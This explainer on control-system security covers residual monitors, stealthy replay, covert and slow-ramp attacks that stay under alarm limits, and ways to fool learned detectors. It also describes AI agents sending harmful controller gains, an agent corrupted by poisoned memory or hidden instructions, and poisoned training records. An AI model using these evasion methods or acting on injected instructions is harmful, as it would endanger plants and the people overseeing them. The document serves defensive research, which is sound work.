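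The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a memory of past residuals:

S[k+1] = max(0, S[k] + |r[k]| − d)

The sum starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. At every step, the monitor subtracts the allowance d to keep ordinary noise from adding up to an alarm. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chamanbaz, Dabbene and Bouffanais, 2019) uses this form.

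If d is 0.02 m and the threshold is 0.1 m, the sudden slip of 0.4 m raises the sum to 0.38 m in one step and triggers the alarm. A steady residual of 0.03 m adds 0.01 m each second and triggers it after 11 seconds. A test that compared each reading separately with a limit of 0.05 m would never flag that residual.

### False alarms and missed harm

Engineers usually choose the limit based on how many false alarms they will tolerate. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) defines the false-alarm rate as the share of readings that set off an alarm when nothing is wrong. For a monitor that tests once a second, a rate of 1% means 864 false alarms a day.

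With one gauge and normally distributed noise, a rate of 864 false alarms a day corresponds to a limit of 2.6 standard deviations. Cutting false alarms to one a day raises the limit to 4.4 standard deviations, so a residual can be about 70% larger without raising an alarm. Cutting them to one a month raises the limit to 5.1.

CUSUM has two settings, an allowance and a threshold. Murguia and Ruths feed it z instead of |r| and show that the allowance must then exceed the number of sensors. Otherwise the sum climbs on noise alone until it causes a false alarm. No exact formula links the threshold to the false-alarm rate, so they approximate the threshold. Chamanbaz and colleagues say that designers usually find it by running many simulations.

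Making deviations easier to detect can also worsen control. Chamanbaz and colleagues simulated two connected tanks, both of which overflowed after an intruder falsified one level reading. Their remedy requires the controller to keep the plant close to the path it predicted a few steps earlier, so that deviations are easier to notice. Control becomes poor if the permitted distance from that path is very small, but the monitor misses more deviations if the distance is large.

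### What an intruder knows, reads and changes

A disturbance is stealthy if the residual stays below the alarm limit of the monitor in use. How an intruder can achieve this depends on their resources. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) describes these resources along three axes: how well the intruder knows the system beforehand, which commands and readings they can observe, and which signals or parts of the plant they can disrupt. Observing data does no physical harm by itself, but it can give the intruder information for a later attack.

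| Attack | Prior knowledge | Data observed | What the intruder changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | None to falsify the data | The readings to be repeated | Those same readings, plus some separate physical act |
| Zero-dynamics | Exact equations of the plant | None | Commands to all the actuators |
| Covert | Exact equations of plant, controller and monitor | Sensor and actuator data | All sensor and actuator channels |
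| Bias injection | The long-run response of the loop and the monitor | None | Some sensor readings, actuator commands or both |

Teixeira and colleagues staged all of these attacks except the covert one on a laboratory rig with four tanks and two pumps. Each pump sends part of its water straight to a lower tank and the rest to an upper tank, which drains into the other lower tank. Gauges measure only the lower tanks. The controller and a Kalman-filter monitor ran on a remote computer connected to the rig by a wireless network.

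The monitor raised an alarm at a residual of 0.40, which allowed 0.15 for normal error plus a margin of 0.25 that the researchers chose for illustration. An attack succeeded if it emptied a tank or made one overflow. The tests show that an attack can cause harm on real equipment without setting off the alarm, but they do not measure how often attacks would succeed against a monitor tuned for that plant.

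The researchers also blocked 90% of the gauge readings. The controller kept using the last value it had received, and the water levels hardly changed. The rig was holding a constant setpoint, so an old reading was nearly as good as a new one.

### Replay

In a replay attack, the intruder records normal readings and sends them again while something harmful happens. Stuxnet did this to the operators' displays. At about 90 seconds in the four-tank test, the intruder began replaying old readings from the gauge on one lower tank, then opened a tap on the upper tank that feeds it. The upper tank was empty by the time the tap closed at 180 seconds. The replay continued until the real level had recovered, at about 280 seconds, and the alarm never sounded.

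The recording came from the same plant at the same setpoint, so it matched the model's prediction and the residual stayed small. The intruder could falsify the reading without using equations, but had to know which gauge the missing water would affect. If the theft had also shown up on the other gauge, replaying a recording of only one gauge would not have hidden it.

Replay works poorly when conditions change. If operators raise the setpoint during the attack, the controller sends more water but the recorded level does not respond. The start or end of a replay can also reveal it, because the recorded value may not match the real one then. A monitor can force a mismatch by adding a test signal to the commands, a method discussed below.

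### Zero-dynamics attacks

Some plants allow a combination of commands whose effects cancel out at every sensor while unmeasured parts of the plant keep changing. On the four-tank rig, turning down pump 2 slowly drains upper tank 3, so less water falls from it into lower tank 1. Turning up pump 1 by the right amount replaces the missing water. The extra water from pump 1 also collects in upper tank 4, whose outflow makes up for what pump 2 no longer delivers to lower tank 2. The gauges on the lower tanks hold steady while tank 3 empties and tank 4 fills.

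The signal that does this has the form

a[k] = g νᵏ

where g is a fixed mix of pump commands and ν is a number determined by the plant's equations, called a zero. If the size of ν is below 1, the attack fades away. If it is above 1, the attack grows at every step until a tank or a pump reaches its limit. The four-tank rig can be set up in either way.

In the test, the attack began at about 30 seconds and tank 3 was empty by 55 seconds, when the residual had risen slightly but was still below the limit. Shortly afterwards, pump 2 reached the end of its range, the cancellation broke down, and the residual rose sharply past the limit, triggering the alarm after the tank had already emptied. Teixeira and colleagues note that oversized pumps make these attacks more dangerous because the intruder can continue for longer before the pumps reach the end of their range.

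A gauge on an upper tank would expose this attack. Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021), in *Grounds for Suspicion*, warn that adding sensors to an existing plant is often hard and expensive. They also mention altering the actuator signals to remove the hidden combination. The single water tank has no such combination, because any change in the pump's flow soon shows on its one gauge.

An intruder can sometimes exploit unmeasured parts of a plant without knowing the exact equations that describe it. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) simulates seven connected reservoirs with a monitor on only one of them. A false pump signal keeps the monitored reservoir within the alarm limit while pushing another reservoir, whose level matters to the operators, well away from its target.

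### Covert attacks

In a covert attack, the intruder adds a signal to the actuator commands, uses the plant's equations to calculate how that signal will change each sensor reading, and subtracts that change from the reading.

For the water tank, the intruder adds 0.01 m³/s to the pump's flow and takes another 0.001 m off the gauge reading each second. The controller would normally counteract the extra flow, but because the reading is falsified, the controller and the monitor receive the same numbers as on a normal day. The attack adds nothing to the residual, and the tank overflows after 1,000 seconds.

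Anand and colleagues describe covert attacks by an intruder with perfect knowledge as provably undetectable, with no upper limit on the damage in the linear model. Perfect knowledge is rare, but an intruder who is slightly wrong about the tank may still go undetected. If they think the floor area is 11 m² when it is 10 m², they subtract slightly too little each second, and the residual settles at 0.9 mm, far below the 20 mm allowance.

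This attack requires the intruder to control every relevant channel, so it fails if the monitor uses even one gauge that the intruder cannot alter.

### Bias injection and the patient ramp

Bias injection is less perfectly hidden than a covert attack but needs fewer resources. The intruder adds constant errors to some commands or readings, sized to keep the final residual under the limit. The intruder introduces these errors gradually because a sudden change would set off the alarm.

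On the four-tank rig, the intruder slowly falsified one pump command and one gauge, starting at about 70 seconds. An upper tank overflowed about 155 seconds later. The intruder then removed the errors and the plant returned to its setpoint. No alarm went off at any stage. The attack showed in the residual, so a tighter limit could have caught it, but would also have caused more false alarms.

The single tank shows why a gradual error is so hard to catch. Ignore noise, and let the gauge reading fall below the true level by a further s metres every second, so that y[k] = x[k] − sk. The pump's effect, B u[k], appears in both the true level and the observer's estimate, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. What remains is

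r[k+1] = (1 − L) r[k] − s

The residual starts at zero and moves towards the value at which it stops changing. There r = (1 − L) r − s, so L r = −s. Ignoring the sign,

residual = slope / L

With a slope of 0.001 m per one-second step and L = 0.1, the residual settles at 0.01 m, because the observer then corrects a tenth of the residual each second, which equals the gauge's drift of 0.001 m. The allowance d is 0.02 m, so the CUSUM sum stays at max(0, 0 + 0.01 − 0.02) = 0 however long the attack lasts.

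A controller that holds the false reading at the setpoint raises the true level by a millimetre a second, so the water goes from 1.0 m to the rim in 1,000 seconds. The simple rule with K = 0.05 lags behind the moving gauge, so its reading settles 0.2 m below the setpoint and the overflow takes about 1,200 seconds. A PID controller also acts on accumulated error, which removes the lag and makes the tank overflow sooner.

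The fastest ramp that leaves the sum at zero has a slope of L × d, or 0.002 m per second, which is also the fastest rate at which the pump can raise the water. With these settings, the monitor cannot flag a slipping gauge at any speed the pump can follow.

Reducing d to 0.005 m would let the monitor catch the original ramp in under a minute. It would also cause a false alarm about two minutes after the town's demand rose from 10 to 16 litres a second, as it could on an ordinary evening. The model uses a constant demand, so the monitor treats the extra water drawn as an error.

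In fact, the monitor cannot tell these cases apart at all. With the gauge slipping, the reading follows

y[k+1] = y[k] + B u[k] − s

If the gauge is accurate but the town draws an extra 0.01 m³/s, the reading follows the same equation, with s = 0.001. The equation is also the same whether the gauge slips because an intruder is falsifying it or because it is wearing out. No choice of L, d or threshold can separate cases that produce identical commands and readings. Telling them apart takes outside evidence, such as a flow meter on the town's supply, a second gauge or a record of who had access to the instrument.

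Real gauges usually age over months instead of minutes, which makes the residual smaller still. An intruder can alter a reading almost as slowly. Azzam and colleagues simulated a chemical reactor in which an intruder slowly lowered the level reading. The reactor overflowed 34 hours after the attack began, and the chi-squared monitor raised no alarm before the level passed its safety limit. Anand and colleagues point out that operators with an imperfect model may mistake a stealthy attack for a model error. The mistake is reasonable because model errors are far more common than attacks.

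### How large the hidden damage can get

Murguia and Ruths calculated how far an intruder can push the monitor's estimate away from the truth without triggering an alarm. They assumed a worst-case intruder who knows the whole system and can falsify every sensor. This intruder reads the true measurements, cancels the noise in the residual and replaces it with a constant just below the alarm limit.

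For a stable plant, one that returns to rest when left alone, the error stays within a bound. The bound grows with the square root of the chi-squared limit α or, if the monitor uses CUSUM, with the square root of the allowance b, so the chi-squared bound is √(α/b) times the CUSUM bound. With two sensors, a false-alarm rate of 1 to 10% and the smallest workable allowance, this ratio is 1.5 to 2.1. In a simulation of a chemical reactor with three sensors and a 2% false-alarm rate, a larger allowance reduced the ratio to 1.28.

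CUSUM has another advantage: to use the full margin below the alarm threshold, an intruder must know the current sum, which the monitor never transmits. Even so, these figures suggest that a better test reduces the hidden error by a modest factor but does not eliminate it.

The bounds do not apply to the water tank, where A = 1 and nothing pulls an error back towards zero. A constant residual of r adds L × r to the error at every step, so the error grows without limit, as it does in the patient ramp. Other plants that accumulate something have the same weakness.

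Damage per unit of time is a more useful measure for such plants. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) reports that Urbina and colleagues proposed in 2016 that engineers compare monitors by the expected time between false alarms and the largest deviation that an undetected attack can cause per unit of time. In that comparison, tests that use past readings, such as CUSUM, did better than tests of single readings. For the tank, the deviation is 0.002 m per second, so an independent hourly check of the level would come far too late.

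Azzam and colleagues turned this kind of calculation into a warning system. Their software continually calculates whether a stealthy attack could take the plant from its present state to an unsafe one, and how close the plant is to that point, rather than trying to detect an attack. At a water level of 1.0 m, an attack would take 500 seconds to make the tank unsafe, but at 1.6 m it would take only 200. Operators could lower the water or send someone to check the tank. In simulations, the warnings came well before an attack could cause damage. But a warning is only weak evidence of an attack, and building the software for a particular plant takes considerable human effort.

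Another approach counts how many signals an intruder has to falsify to stay hidden. Anand and colleagues report that, on a standard test model of a power grid with 14 connection points, an attack on one generator has to involve two further actuators to be perfectly undetectable, while an attack on another has to involve six. Adding sensors can raise the count even if they are unprotected, because the intruder has to falsify their signals too. The count can also change sharply when the grid's configuration changes, so a grid that was hard to attack may become easy to attack.

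Anand and colleagues' review shows that these methods are still far from routine use on large plants. Most of them assume that the plant is linear and that both the operator and the intruder know its equations exactly. The time needed for the usual calculations grows at least with the cube of the number of state variables, and a model of the Swedish power grid has about 3,100 of them. Methods for nonlinear plants mostly leave out the requirement that an attack stay hidden. Researchers have also done much less work on combined attacks, such as blocking one sensor while falsifying another.

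The review also describes a problem with designing a controller only to minimise possible damage. For a stable plant, the best design by that measure is a controller with a gain of zero. It ignores all readings, so false ones cannot affect it, but it also cannot respond to true ones.

### Detectors that learn from recorded data

Writing accurate equations for a whole waterworks takes a lot of work, so many researchers train detectors on recorded data instead. Erba and Tippenhauer tested four of these model-free detectors, using data from SWaT, a room-sized water treatment testbed in Singapore, and BATADAL, a simulated water distribution network. The fourth detector used a simulator of SWaT.

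The data already contained attacks on the process. Erba and Tippenhauer hid them by replacing the readings during each attack with recorded normal readings, each sensor's average value, or random numbers with the sensor's usual average and spread. None of these methods requires knowledge of the physics. The table gives each detector's recall, the share of readings taken during attacks that it flagged.

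| Detector | Original data | Recorded readings | Constant average | Random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the normal pattern of one SWaT level gauge | 63% | 7% | 6% | 6% |
| Learns rules linking all BATADAL sensors | 47% | 1% | 0.05% | 49% |
| Predicts one BATADAL pressure sensor and applies CUSUM | 28% | 0.5% | 0% | 31% |
| Compares three simulated SWaT sensors over time | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

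Constant sensor readings defeated three of the four detectors, although a flat line would make most operators suspicious. The pressure detector predicts each reading from the previous twenty, and a constant series is easy to predict. The rule-based detector looks for broken relationships between events, and frozen sensors produce no events. Falsifying only 4 of the rule-based detector's 43 signals with constant or recorded values cut its recall to about 1%.

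Random values were less effective at evading some detectors because the values fluctuate in ways that real water measurements do not. Halving their spread cut the pressure detector's recall to 0.5%.

The detector in the last row was harder to defeat because it compares several sensors with each other and with their values 100 steps later. When Erba and Tippenhauer retrained it on one sensor at a time, all of their methods defeated it. When they removed the comparison over time, sending a constant value was enough to defeat it. Replaying recorded readings from all three sensors defeated even the complete version, but it flagged 77% when the intruder could replay only two.

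Erba and Tippenhauer rebuilt the two BATADAL detectors from published descriptions but could not reproduce the original results for the rule-based detector on SWaT data. The drops in recall are therefore better evidence than the starting levels. The SWaT gauge detector also flagged 9% of normal readings, which amounts to more than two hours of false alarms a day.

### Adding a test signal

A monitor can test whether readings are live by making a small change and checking that the plant responds. In physical watermarking, the controller adds a random signal to its commands, and the monitor looks for the effect of that signal in the readings. Recorded readings show the effect of an earlier signal instead of the current one.

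However, the test signal disturbs the plant all the time. Suppose an intruder replays a constant reading for the tank while the controller adds a test flow p to the pump. The same algebra as for the ramp gives a residual of B p / L. Since B and L are both 0.1, a test flow of 0.005 m³/s, half the pump's normal output, produces a residual of only 0.005 m. To exceed the allowance of 0.02 m, the controller would have to add more than 0.02 m³/s, which is all of the pump's spare capacity. A detector that looks for the test pattern over many readings could use a smaller signal, but it would take longer to detect the replay. Azzam and colleagues warn that the loss of control performance may be unacceptable in safety-critical systems, though they give no figures.

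Watermarking also fails to detect a slow ramp. A gauge whose reading drifts slowly still responds to every change in the pump's flow, so it passes the test. A covert attack also passes, because the intruder removes only the effect of their own added signal and leaves the response to the controller's commands intact.

Multiplicative watermarking is meant to detect covert attacks. A device at the sensor passes each reading through a secret filter before sending it, and another filter at the controller reverses the change, so the watermark does not disturb the plant in normal operation. An intruder who doesn't know the filter subtracts the wrong signal, which leaves a trace in the residual. Anand and colleagues describe versions that keep switching filters so that an intruder cannot learn them. The method needs extra equipment at the sensor, and it cannot detect a worn gauge, because the error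 is already in the reading when it reaches the filter.

### A monitor on a compromised host

Teixeira and colleagues place the monitor beside the controller, where it uses the same readings the controller receives. The intruder they consider alters data as it crosses the network. Murguia and Ruths note that malicious software on the controller's own equipment can also alter true readings after they arrive and before they are used.

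An intruder who controls that host can also change the monitor. They can raise the allowance, set the residual to zero or stop the alarm from leaving the computer, so they don't need to attack slowly or know the plant's equations. The rewritten PLC that floods the site in 500 seconds can report a residual of zero the whole time. The secret filter doesn't help either, because the host has to hold the information that reverses it.

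Moving the monitor to another computer helps only if its data does not pass through a compromised controller. In the setup that Erba and Tippenhauer tested, the detector runs on a central server and receives its readings from the PLCs. A compromised PLC can send true readings to its own control program and false ones to the server.

The monitor therefore needs at least one measurement that does not pass through the suspect host. Erba and Tippenhauer describe a monitor for autonomous vehicles that works only if at least one sensor and one actuator report correct values. At the tank, a separate device could have its own level gauge and a flow meter on the pump. An intruder would then have to compromise both systems or tamper with the instruments on site.

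Even when the data has not been falsified, a residual monitor checks only whether the plant responds to commands as the model predicts. If someone changes the feedback gain K, the observer still receives the same commands as the pump, so its predictions stay correct and the residual does not change.

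## Harmful changes to a controller's settings

The tank's rule, u = −Ky, runs the pump harder when the water is low because K is positive. If someone changes K from 0.05 to −0.05, the same rule runs the pump harder when the tank is too full. The gauge is still accurate, the PLC still computes its rule correctly and nobody has sent the pump a false command, but an error of one centimetre above the setpoint now grows by half a per cent each second. After about 12 minutes the water is 0.4 m too high and the pump is at full power. The level then rises steadily at two millimetres a second, and the tank overflows five minutes later.

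### The parameter channel

An AI agent that tunes a controller sends new gains, weights or setpoints through the parameter channel. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *Stable but Unsafe*, study what happens when a bad gain arrives by this route. They write the controller as

u[k] = −K x̂[k] + r[k]

Here x̂ is the observer's estimate of the plant's state. The symbol r, used earlier for the residual, now means the reference signal, which carries the setpoint. The agent issues a new K from time to time, and the controller uses each one until the next arrives.

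A setpoint that is 0.1 m too high raises the water by only 0.1 m, but a wrong gain changes the response to every later error, so its effect grows with the error.

A common argument for letting language models tune controllers is weaker when the model sets gains rather than setpoints. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) describes the model as a slow generator of settings for a fast conventional controller, and treats its mistakes as bounded disturbances that a robust loop can absorb. This is reasonable for setpoints, but a gain that is wrong by ΔK adds −ΔK x̂ to the command, which has no fixed limit because it depends on the state. An attacker would also choose the error deliberately, so a low probability of large accidental errors offers little protection. Du and Chan present their argument as a design template, not a theorem, and call the lack of formal stability proofs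 the field's central open problem.

### Why the residual does not change

A residual monitor misses a changed gain because its observer usually runs beside the controller and receives the same command as the plant. Let e = x − x̂ be the observer's error, w random disturbance to the plant and v sensor noise. Subtracting the observer's equation from the plant's removes the command term, B u[k], and leaves

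e[k+1] = (A − LC) e[k] + w[k] − L v[k]

The residual y − C x̂ equals C e + v, which does not depend on the controller gain K. The monitor therefore cannot detect a change to K, however far the plant swings.

This result depends on an accurate linear model. A real valve that reaches its limit delivers less than the controller commands, and a large swing can take a plant into conditions its model does not describe. Either would probably disturb the residual, but only after the swing had begun.

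### Stable loops that still swing

If the observer's estimate is accurate and there is no noise or reference input, the state follows x[k+1] = (A − BK) x[k]. Each eigenvalue of A − BK is the factor by which one pattern of disturbance multiplies at each step. The spectral radius ρ is the largest magnitude of any eigenvalue. If ρ is below 1, every disturbance eventually dies away and the loop is stable. The tank normally has ρ = 0.995. Reversing the gain raises it to 1.005, so a simple stability check would reject that change.

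A new gain can pass the check and still cause a flood. Suppose K falls from 0.05 to 0.004, which gives ρ = 0.9996, and the town's demand halves overnight to five litres a second. The water would settle 0.1 m above the setpoint with the old gain and 1.25 m above it with the new one. The rim is only 1.0 m above the setpoint, and the water reaches it in a little over an hour.

Plants with more than one state can also swing widely before they settle. Take a closed loop whose matrix has 0.9 twice on the diagonal and 10 above it:

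x₁[k+1] = 0.9 x₁[k] + 10 x₂[k]

x₂[k+1] = 0.9 x₂[k]

Although both eigenvalues are 0.9, which looks safer than the tank's 0.995, a disturbance can grow about 39-fold before it dies away. If the system starts at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, x₁ is 10 after one step, 18 after two and 24.3 after three. x₂ shrinks by a tenth at each step, but each step also adds ten times x₂ to x₁. After k steps, x₁ = 10k × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹, which peaks at about 38.7 on the ninth and tenth steps and does not fall below 1, the size of the original disturbance, until step 63.

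Engineers measure this with the peak amplification

Γ(M) = the largest value of ‖Mᵏ‖ over all k

where M is the closed-loop matrix and ‖Mᵏ‖ is the most that k steps can stretch any starting state. The cause of a large Γ lies in the eigenvectors, the patterns of disturbance that keep their shape from step to step. If they are perpendicular, a stable loop never amplifies anything and Γ = 1. If they are nearly parallel, a small disturbance can consist of two large patterns that almost cancel. The patterns decay at different rates, the cancellation fails and the large parts appear. In the example above, the two eigenvectors have merged into one.

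The swing always dies away in linear equations, but a real plant may not recover. Apkarian and Noll (2019) note in *Optimizing the Kreiss constant* that large swings can trigger nonlinear effects that make a well-damped system unstable, a phenomenon familiar in fluid dynamics. *Minimizing transients via the Kreiss system norm* (2023) explains that a nonlinear plant may return to its operating point only from a limited region of states, and a swing can carry it out of that region.

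### Gain manipulation on a simulated vehicle

Eslami and Yu give the defender a stability check, in which the agent and the controller each compute ρ(A − BK) and reject any gain K for which it is 1 or more. They call an attack stealthy if every gain passes, and they find that such an attack can still do two kinds of harm. In stability-margin erosion, the gain drifts a little at each update and ρ gradually rises towards 1. In transient amplification, a single replacement of the gain keeps the loop stable but raises Γ.

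For slow drift, they use the Bauer–Fike theorem, which limits how far eigenvalues can move when a matrix changes. Let V be the matrix of eigenvectors. Its condition number κ(V) = ‖V‖ ‖V⁻¹‖ is 1 when they are perpendicular and grows as they become more nearly parallel. If the gain moves by an amount α in a fixed direction E at each update, then after n updates

ρ(new) ≤ ρ(old) + κ(V) × α × n × ‖BE‖

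The loop is certain to be stable while the right-hand side is below 1.

The test case is a linear model of a vehicle with steering at the front and rear. Its four states are sideways speed, turning rate, sideways position error and roll angle. The controller acts every 0.05 seconds, and the agent can change the gain once a second. The original gain gives ρ = 0.854, which leaves a margin of 0.146. With α = 0.002, each update could reduce that margin by about 0.072, so the theorem guarantees stability for only two updates.

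In the simulation, the loop became unstable after 138 updates in one direction of drift and 149 in another. The guarantee was correct but far too conservative for an operator to use it to estimate how much time was left. A rougher estimate, based on how fast the largest eigenvalue first moved, gave 116 updates for the slower direction. By update 138, the gain had changed by only about a quarter of its original size. The spectral radius dipped after about 55 seconds and then rose again, so the stability margin briefly improved partway through the attack.

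For a single replacement, the Kreiss matrix theorem gives a lower and an upper limit on the swing:

Kr(M) ≤ Γ(M) ≤ e × n × Kr(M)

Here n is the number of states, e is about 2.718, and Kr(M) is the Kreiss constant, the largest value of (|z| − 1) ‖(zI − M)⁻¹‖ over all complex numbers z with |z| > 1. The constant measures how far a small change to the matrix could push an eigenvalue past the stability limit, relative to the size of the change.

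One replacement gain left the spectral radius at 0.908, so it passed the check comfortably. However, peak amplification rose from 3.07 to 244.3, about 80 times the normal value. The Kreiss constant was 125.4, which by the theorem put peak amplification between 125.4 and 1,364. The swing peaked one second after the change, just as the agent's next update was due, and then died away. Similar changes at later updates could cause further swings, even if each gain passed the check on its own.

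Eslami and Yu also prove that requiring ρ to be below 1 puts no upper limit on Γ if the actuators can produce a closed loop with the awkward kind of eigenvectors. The worst case becomes finite if the defender keeps ρ under a fixed limit below 1 and caps the size of the gain change.

These results show by counterexample that a stability check is not enough, but they are much weaker evidence of what would happen on a road. The state mixes speeds, angles and a distance, so 244.3 is not a measurement in metres. Eslami and Yu suggest that the vehicle could leave its lane or need more steering than it has, but their linear model does not include lane edges or steering limits. They also assume an attacker who knows the vehicle's equations and normal gain and can read the parameter channel.

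Eslami and Yu also favour the defender by assuming that the gains change slowly enough for the switching itself to be harmless. Without that condition, switching between two stable gains can make the loop unstable. For example, the matrix in the two-state example and its mirror image, which has the 10 below the diagonal, both have a spectral radius of 0.9, but if the loop alternates between them at every step, a disturbance can grow about 100-fold every two steps.

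### Drones that accept bad settings

Harmful settings are easier to demonstrate on drones, whose flight software exposes hundreds of adjustable values. In *Control Parameters Considered Harmful*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2021) searched for harmful combinations of these values in ArduPilot, a widely used open-source flight controller. They confirmed 2,036 combinations that made the drone unstable even though every value was within its recommended range. They then tried 106 of them on real drones, which strayed from their paths or crashed.

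They also found 564 configurations that the software refused before take-off but accepted in flight. Its check did not cover the parameter channel during flight, when a bad setting could do the most harm. These failures are better evidence of physical danger than the vehicle simulation because nobody had to know the drone's equations to cause them. The failures do not show how often an AI agent would choose such settings.

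A language model can also use the channel to repair bad settings. *RisConFix* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) connected one to a simulated drone running ArduPilot. When the drone strayed, stalled in place, lost thrust or crashed, the software sent the model the type of fault, the current settings and the recommended ranges. It then uploaded the model's new values mid-flight, allowing up to five attempts. Across 1,421 faulty configurations, DeepSeek repaired 97% with an average of 1.17 attempts, and Qwen repaired 82% with an average of 2.91.

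These are good results for drones that were already in trouble. But *RisConFix* describes no stability check before the upload, and the prompt relies on the same kind of recommended ranges that failed to exclude the bad combinations. New settings are therefore tested only in flight. In 862 of the flights that Qwen repaired, at least one earlier attempt had failed. A failed attempt does no damage in a simulator, but it may leave a real drone too low to try again.

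### Checking a gain before using it

A cryptographic signature lets the controller confirm that a gain came from the agent and reject one that an intruder swapped in transit. The controller can also send back the gain it received, so that the agent can compare it with the one it sent. Neither method helps if the agent itself is corrupted, for example by false entries in its memory or by instructions hidden in a document it reads. The agent then signs and sends a bad gain, both checks pass, and the controller applies it.

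The alternative is to test what the gain would do. Eslami and Yu propose two checks at each update. The first is meant to catch slow drift. It tracks the margin, 1 − ρ, and raises an alarm if the margin keeps falling. The second computes Γ and rejects any gain that would push it above a set limit, which would have stopped the replacement that raised Γ to 244.3. They call the checks preliminary and have not tested them as working monitors.

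The calculations are practical for small systems. To find Γ, software can multiply the closed-loop matrix by itself repeatedly and record the largest result. For continuous-time systems, Apkarian and Noll computed the Kreiss constant of a 50-state test matrix in 22 seconds and of a 100-state one in about two minutes, on 2019 computers. That is fast enough for a plant whose agent changes settings a few times a day, but not for a large plant whose settings change every second. Apkarian and Noll also show that engineers can design feedback to keep the constant small, but an attacker who replaces the gain removes that protection.

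A simpler rule that caps the change in any one update would have caught the vehicle's replacement gain, which differed from the original by almost the size of the original itself. It would have missed the drift, where each step was about 500 times smaller. A cap on the total distance from the last gain an engineer approved would catch both. Adaptive controllers can also drift without an attacker, so this cap is useful even where nobody expects an intrusion.

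Full simulation tests more than any of these formulas. Shou and colleagues, whose models tuned chemical processes, recommend that industrial users keep a layer of analysis and closed-loop testing between the model and the plant. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, built one for machines that carry thin film between rollers. Each gain change that their agents propose has to pass three tests in a simulator:

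- The motor commands stay within limits on their size and on how fast they change.
- A combined score for tracking error, overshoot and settling time improves.
- The worst deviation stays within a tolerance when the film and rollers differ somewhat from the model.

The third test should reject many gains that cause a large swing, but only if the simulated run includes a disturbance that triggers the swing. In a trial, two rounds of changes cut the tension error from 2.36 to 1.04 newtons, even though some values in the checking model were wrong by up to 50%. The "real" machine in the trial was also a simulation, and none of the agents was hostile.

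Another agent in the same system builds the simulator from operating data and later updates it. False data could therefore lead one agent to propose a bad gain and also make that gain look safe in the simulator.

### Poisoned data in controller design

Many modern methods compute a controller directly from a recorded experiment, without first writing down the plant's equations. Engineers apply a series of commands, record how the plant responds, and use an algorithm to find settings that fit the data. Someone who alters the record can make the algorithm produce a bad controller without touching the plant, the algorithm or the parameter channel.

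Russo and Proutiere (2021) published the first analysis of this attack in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*. They simulated a flexible mechanical transmission, a standard test for controller design, and assumed that the attacker knew the design method. Carefully chosen changes amounting to 20% of the recorded commands and 5.7% of the recorded readings made 88.9% of 512 simulated loops unstable. Random noise added to the commands at the same 20% level did little harm, so the effects of ordinary measurement error are a poor guide to the danger of deliberate changes.

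The command record mattered most. When it was intact, no more than 0.2% of the loops became unstable. Engineers can check this part of the record against their own copy of the commands they applied.

More informative data did not reliably protect the design. The 88.9% instability rate came from an experiment with constantly varying commands, which normally give a better controller. With the same amount of poisoning, a single step command led to instability in only 1.56% of cases. But when the readings were altered by just 1%, the varying commands led to instability in no cases, and the step command did in 47.1%. *Data-Driven Control and Data-Poisoning attacks in Buildings* (2021), a case study of the KTH Live-In Lab, likewise found that shorter records seemed to make one of its designs more robust.

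Protecting the commands is not enough against larger changes. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026) alter only the recorded states, not the commands. Their attacker knows only that the designer wants a stable loop, and doesn't know the plant's equations or the design method.

The altered record describes a plant with the matrix A + δI instead of A, where I is the identity matrix and the attacker chooses the number δ. The designer finds a gain that stabilises this false plant, so the eigenvalues of the false loop are all smaller than 1 in size. The eigenvalues of the true loop are the same numbers minus δ. If δ is 2 or more in size, they are all larger than 1 in size, so the true loop is unstable whichever gain the designer chose. With δ = −2, the water tank's A of 1 appears to be −1. Every gain that stabilises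 this false tank is negative, like the reversed gain that floods the real one.

Digge and colleagues confirmed the result on a simulated chemical reactor. The design software reported a valid solution, but the real loop diverged. A stability check based on the same record would also have passed the gain, because it would have tested the gain against the false plant.

The attack is crude, however. If δ is smaller than 2, some choices of gain still work on the true plant. The false reactor record moved far from the true one within a few samples. A false record for the tank would show the water jumping from one side of the setpoint to the other every second while the pump exactly matched demand, which any operator would know is impossible. Digge and colleagues think that more selective changes could do the same damage with less distortion, but they have not demonstrated this.

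The operator can reject the record only because they know something about water that is not in the data. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) proves more generally that if an attacker can arbitrarily alter part of the recorded output, no test of the dataset alone can detect the change. It also shows that this part of the output is useless for any design that needs a worst-case guarantee.

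Secure DeePC, a defense against this poisoning, starts by controlling the plant with only the protected records. Once the commands have varied enough to reveal how the plant behaves, it uses live measurements to reconstruct the rest of the dataset, then switches to full control. Under certain conditions, it eventually performs as well as a controller that has the correct model. It withstood the poisoning in simulations, but the sensors must be trustworthy during the reconstruction.

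## Drift and miscalibration without an attacker

Secure DeePC works only if the sensors it relies on stay accurate. Sensors lose accuracy without anyone tampering with them, and the rest of a control loop changes too. Four different things can drift:

- A sensor's reading can move away from the true value, as when the tank's gauge slips and reads 0.3 m low.
- The plant can change while the controller's settings stay the same, as when the pump wears and delivers half the flow it should.
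- A controller that adjusts its own parameters can move them away from the values that suit the plant.
- A learned model can stay exactly as it was while conditions move outside the data it learned from, as when the town grows and its evening demand exceeds anything in the records.

### From a wrong reading to a wrong level

A gauge error changes the actual water level when a controller runs the pump, but only the displayed level when a person runs it by hand and ignores the gauge. Integral control, the part of a PID controller that acts on accumulated error, keeps changing the command until the gauge reading matches the setpoint. If the setpoint is 1.0 m and the gauge reads 0.3 m low, the controller holds the water at 1.3 m while the display shows 1.0 m.

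Tighter control generally passes on more of a sensor's error. Take a plant that returns to rest when left alone, with x[k+1] = a x[k] + B u[k], and a sensor that reads b too low. Under the simple rule u = −K(x − b), the state settles at

x = BKb / (1 − a + BK)

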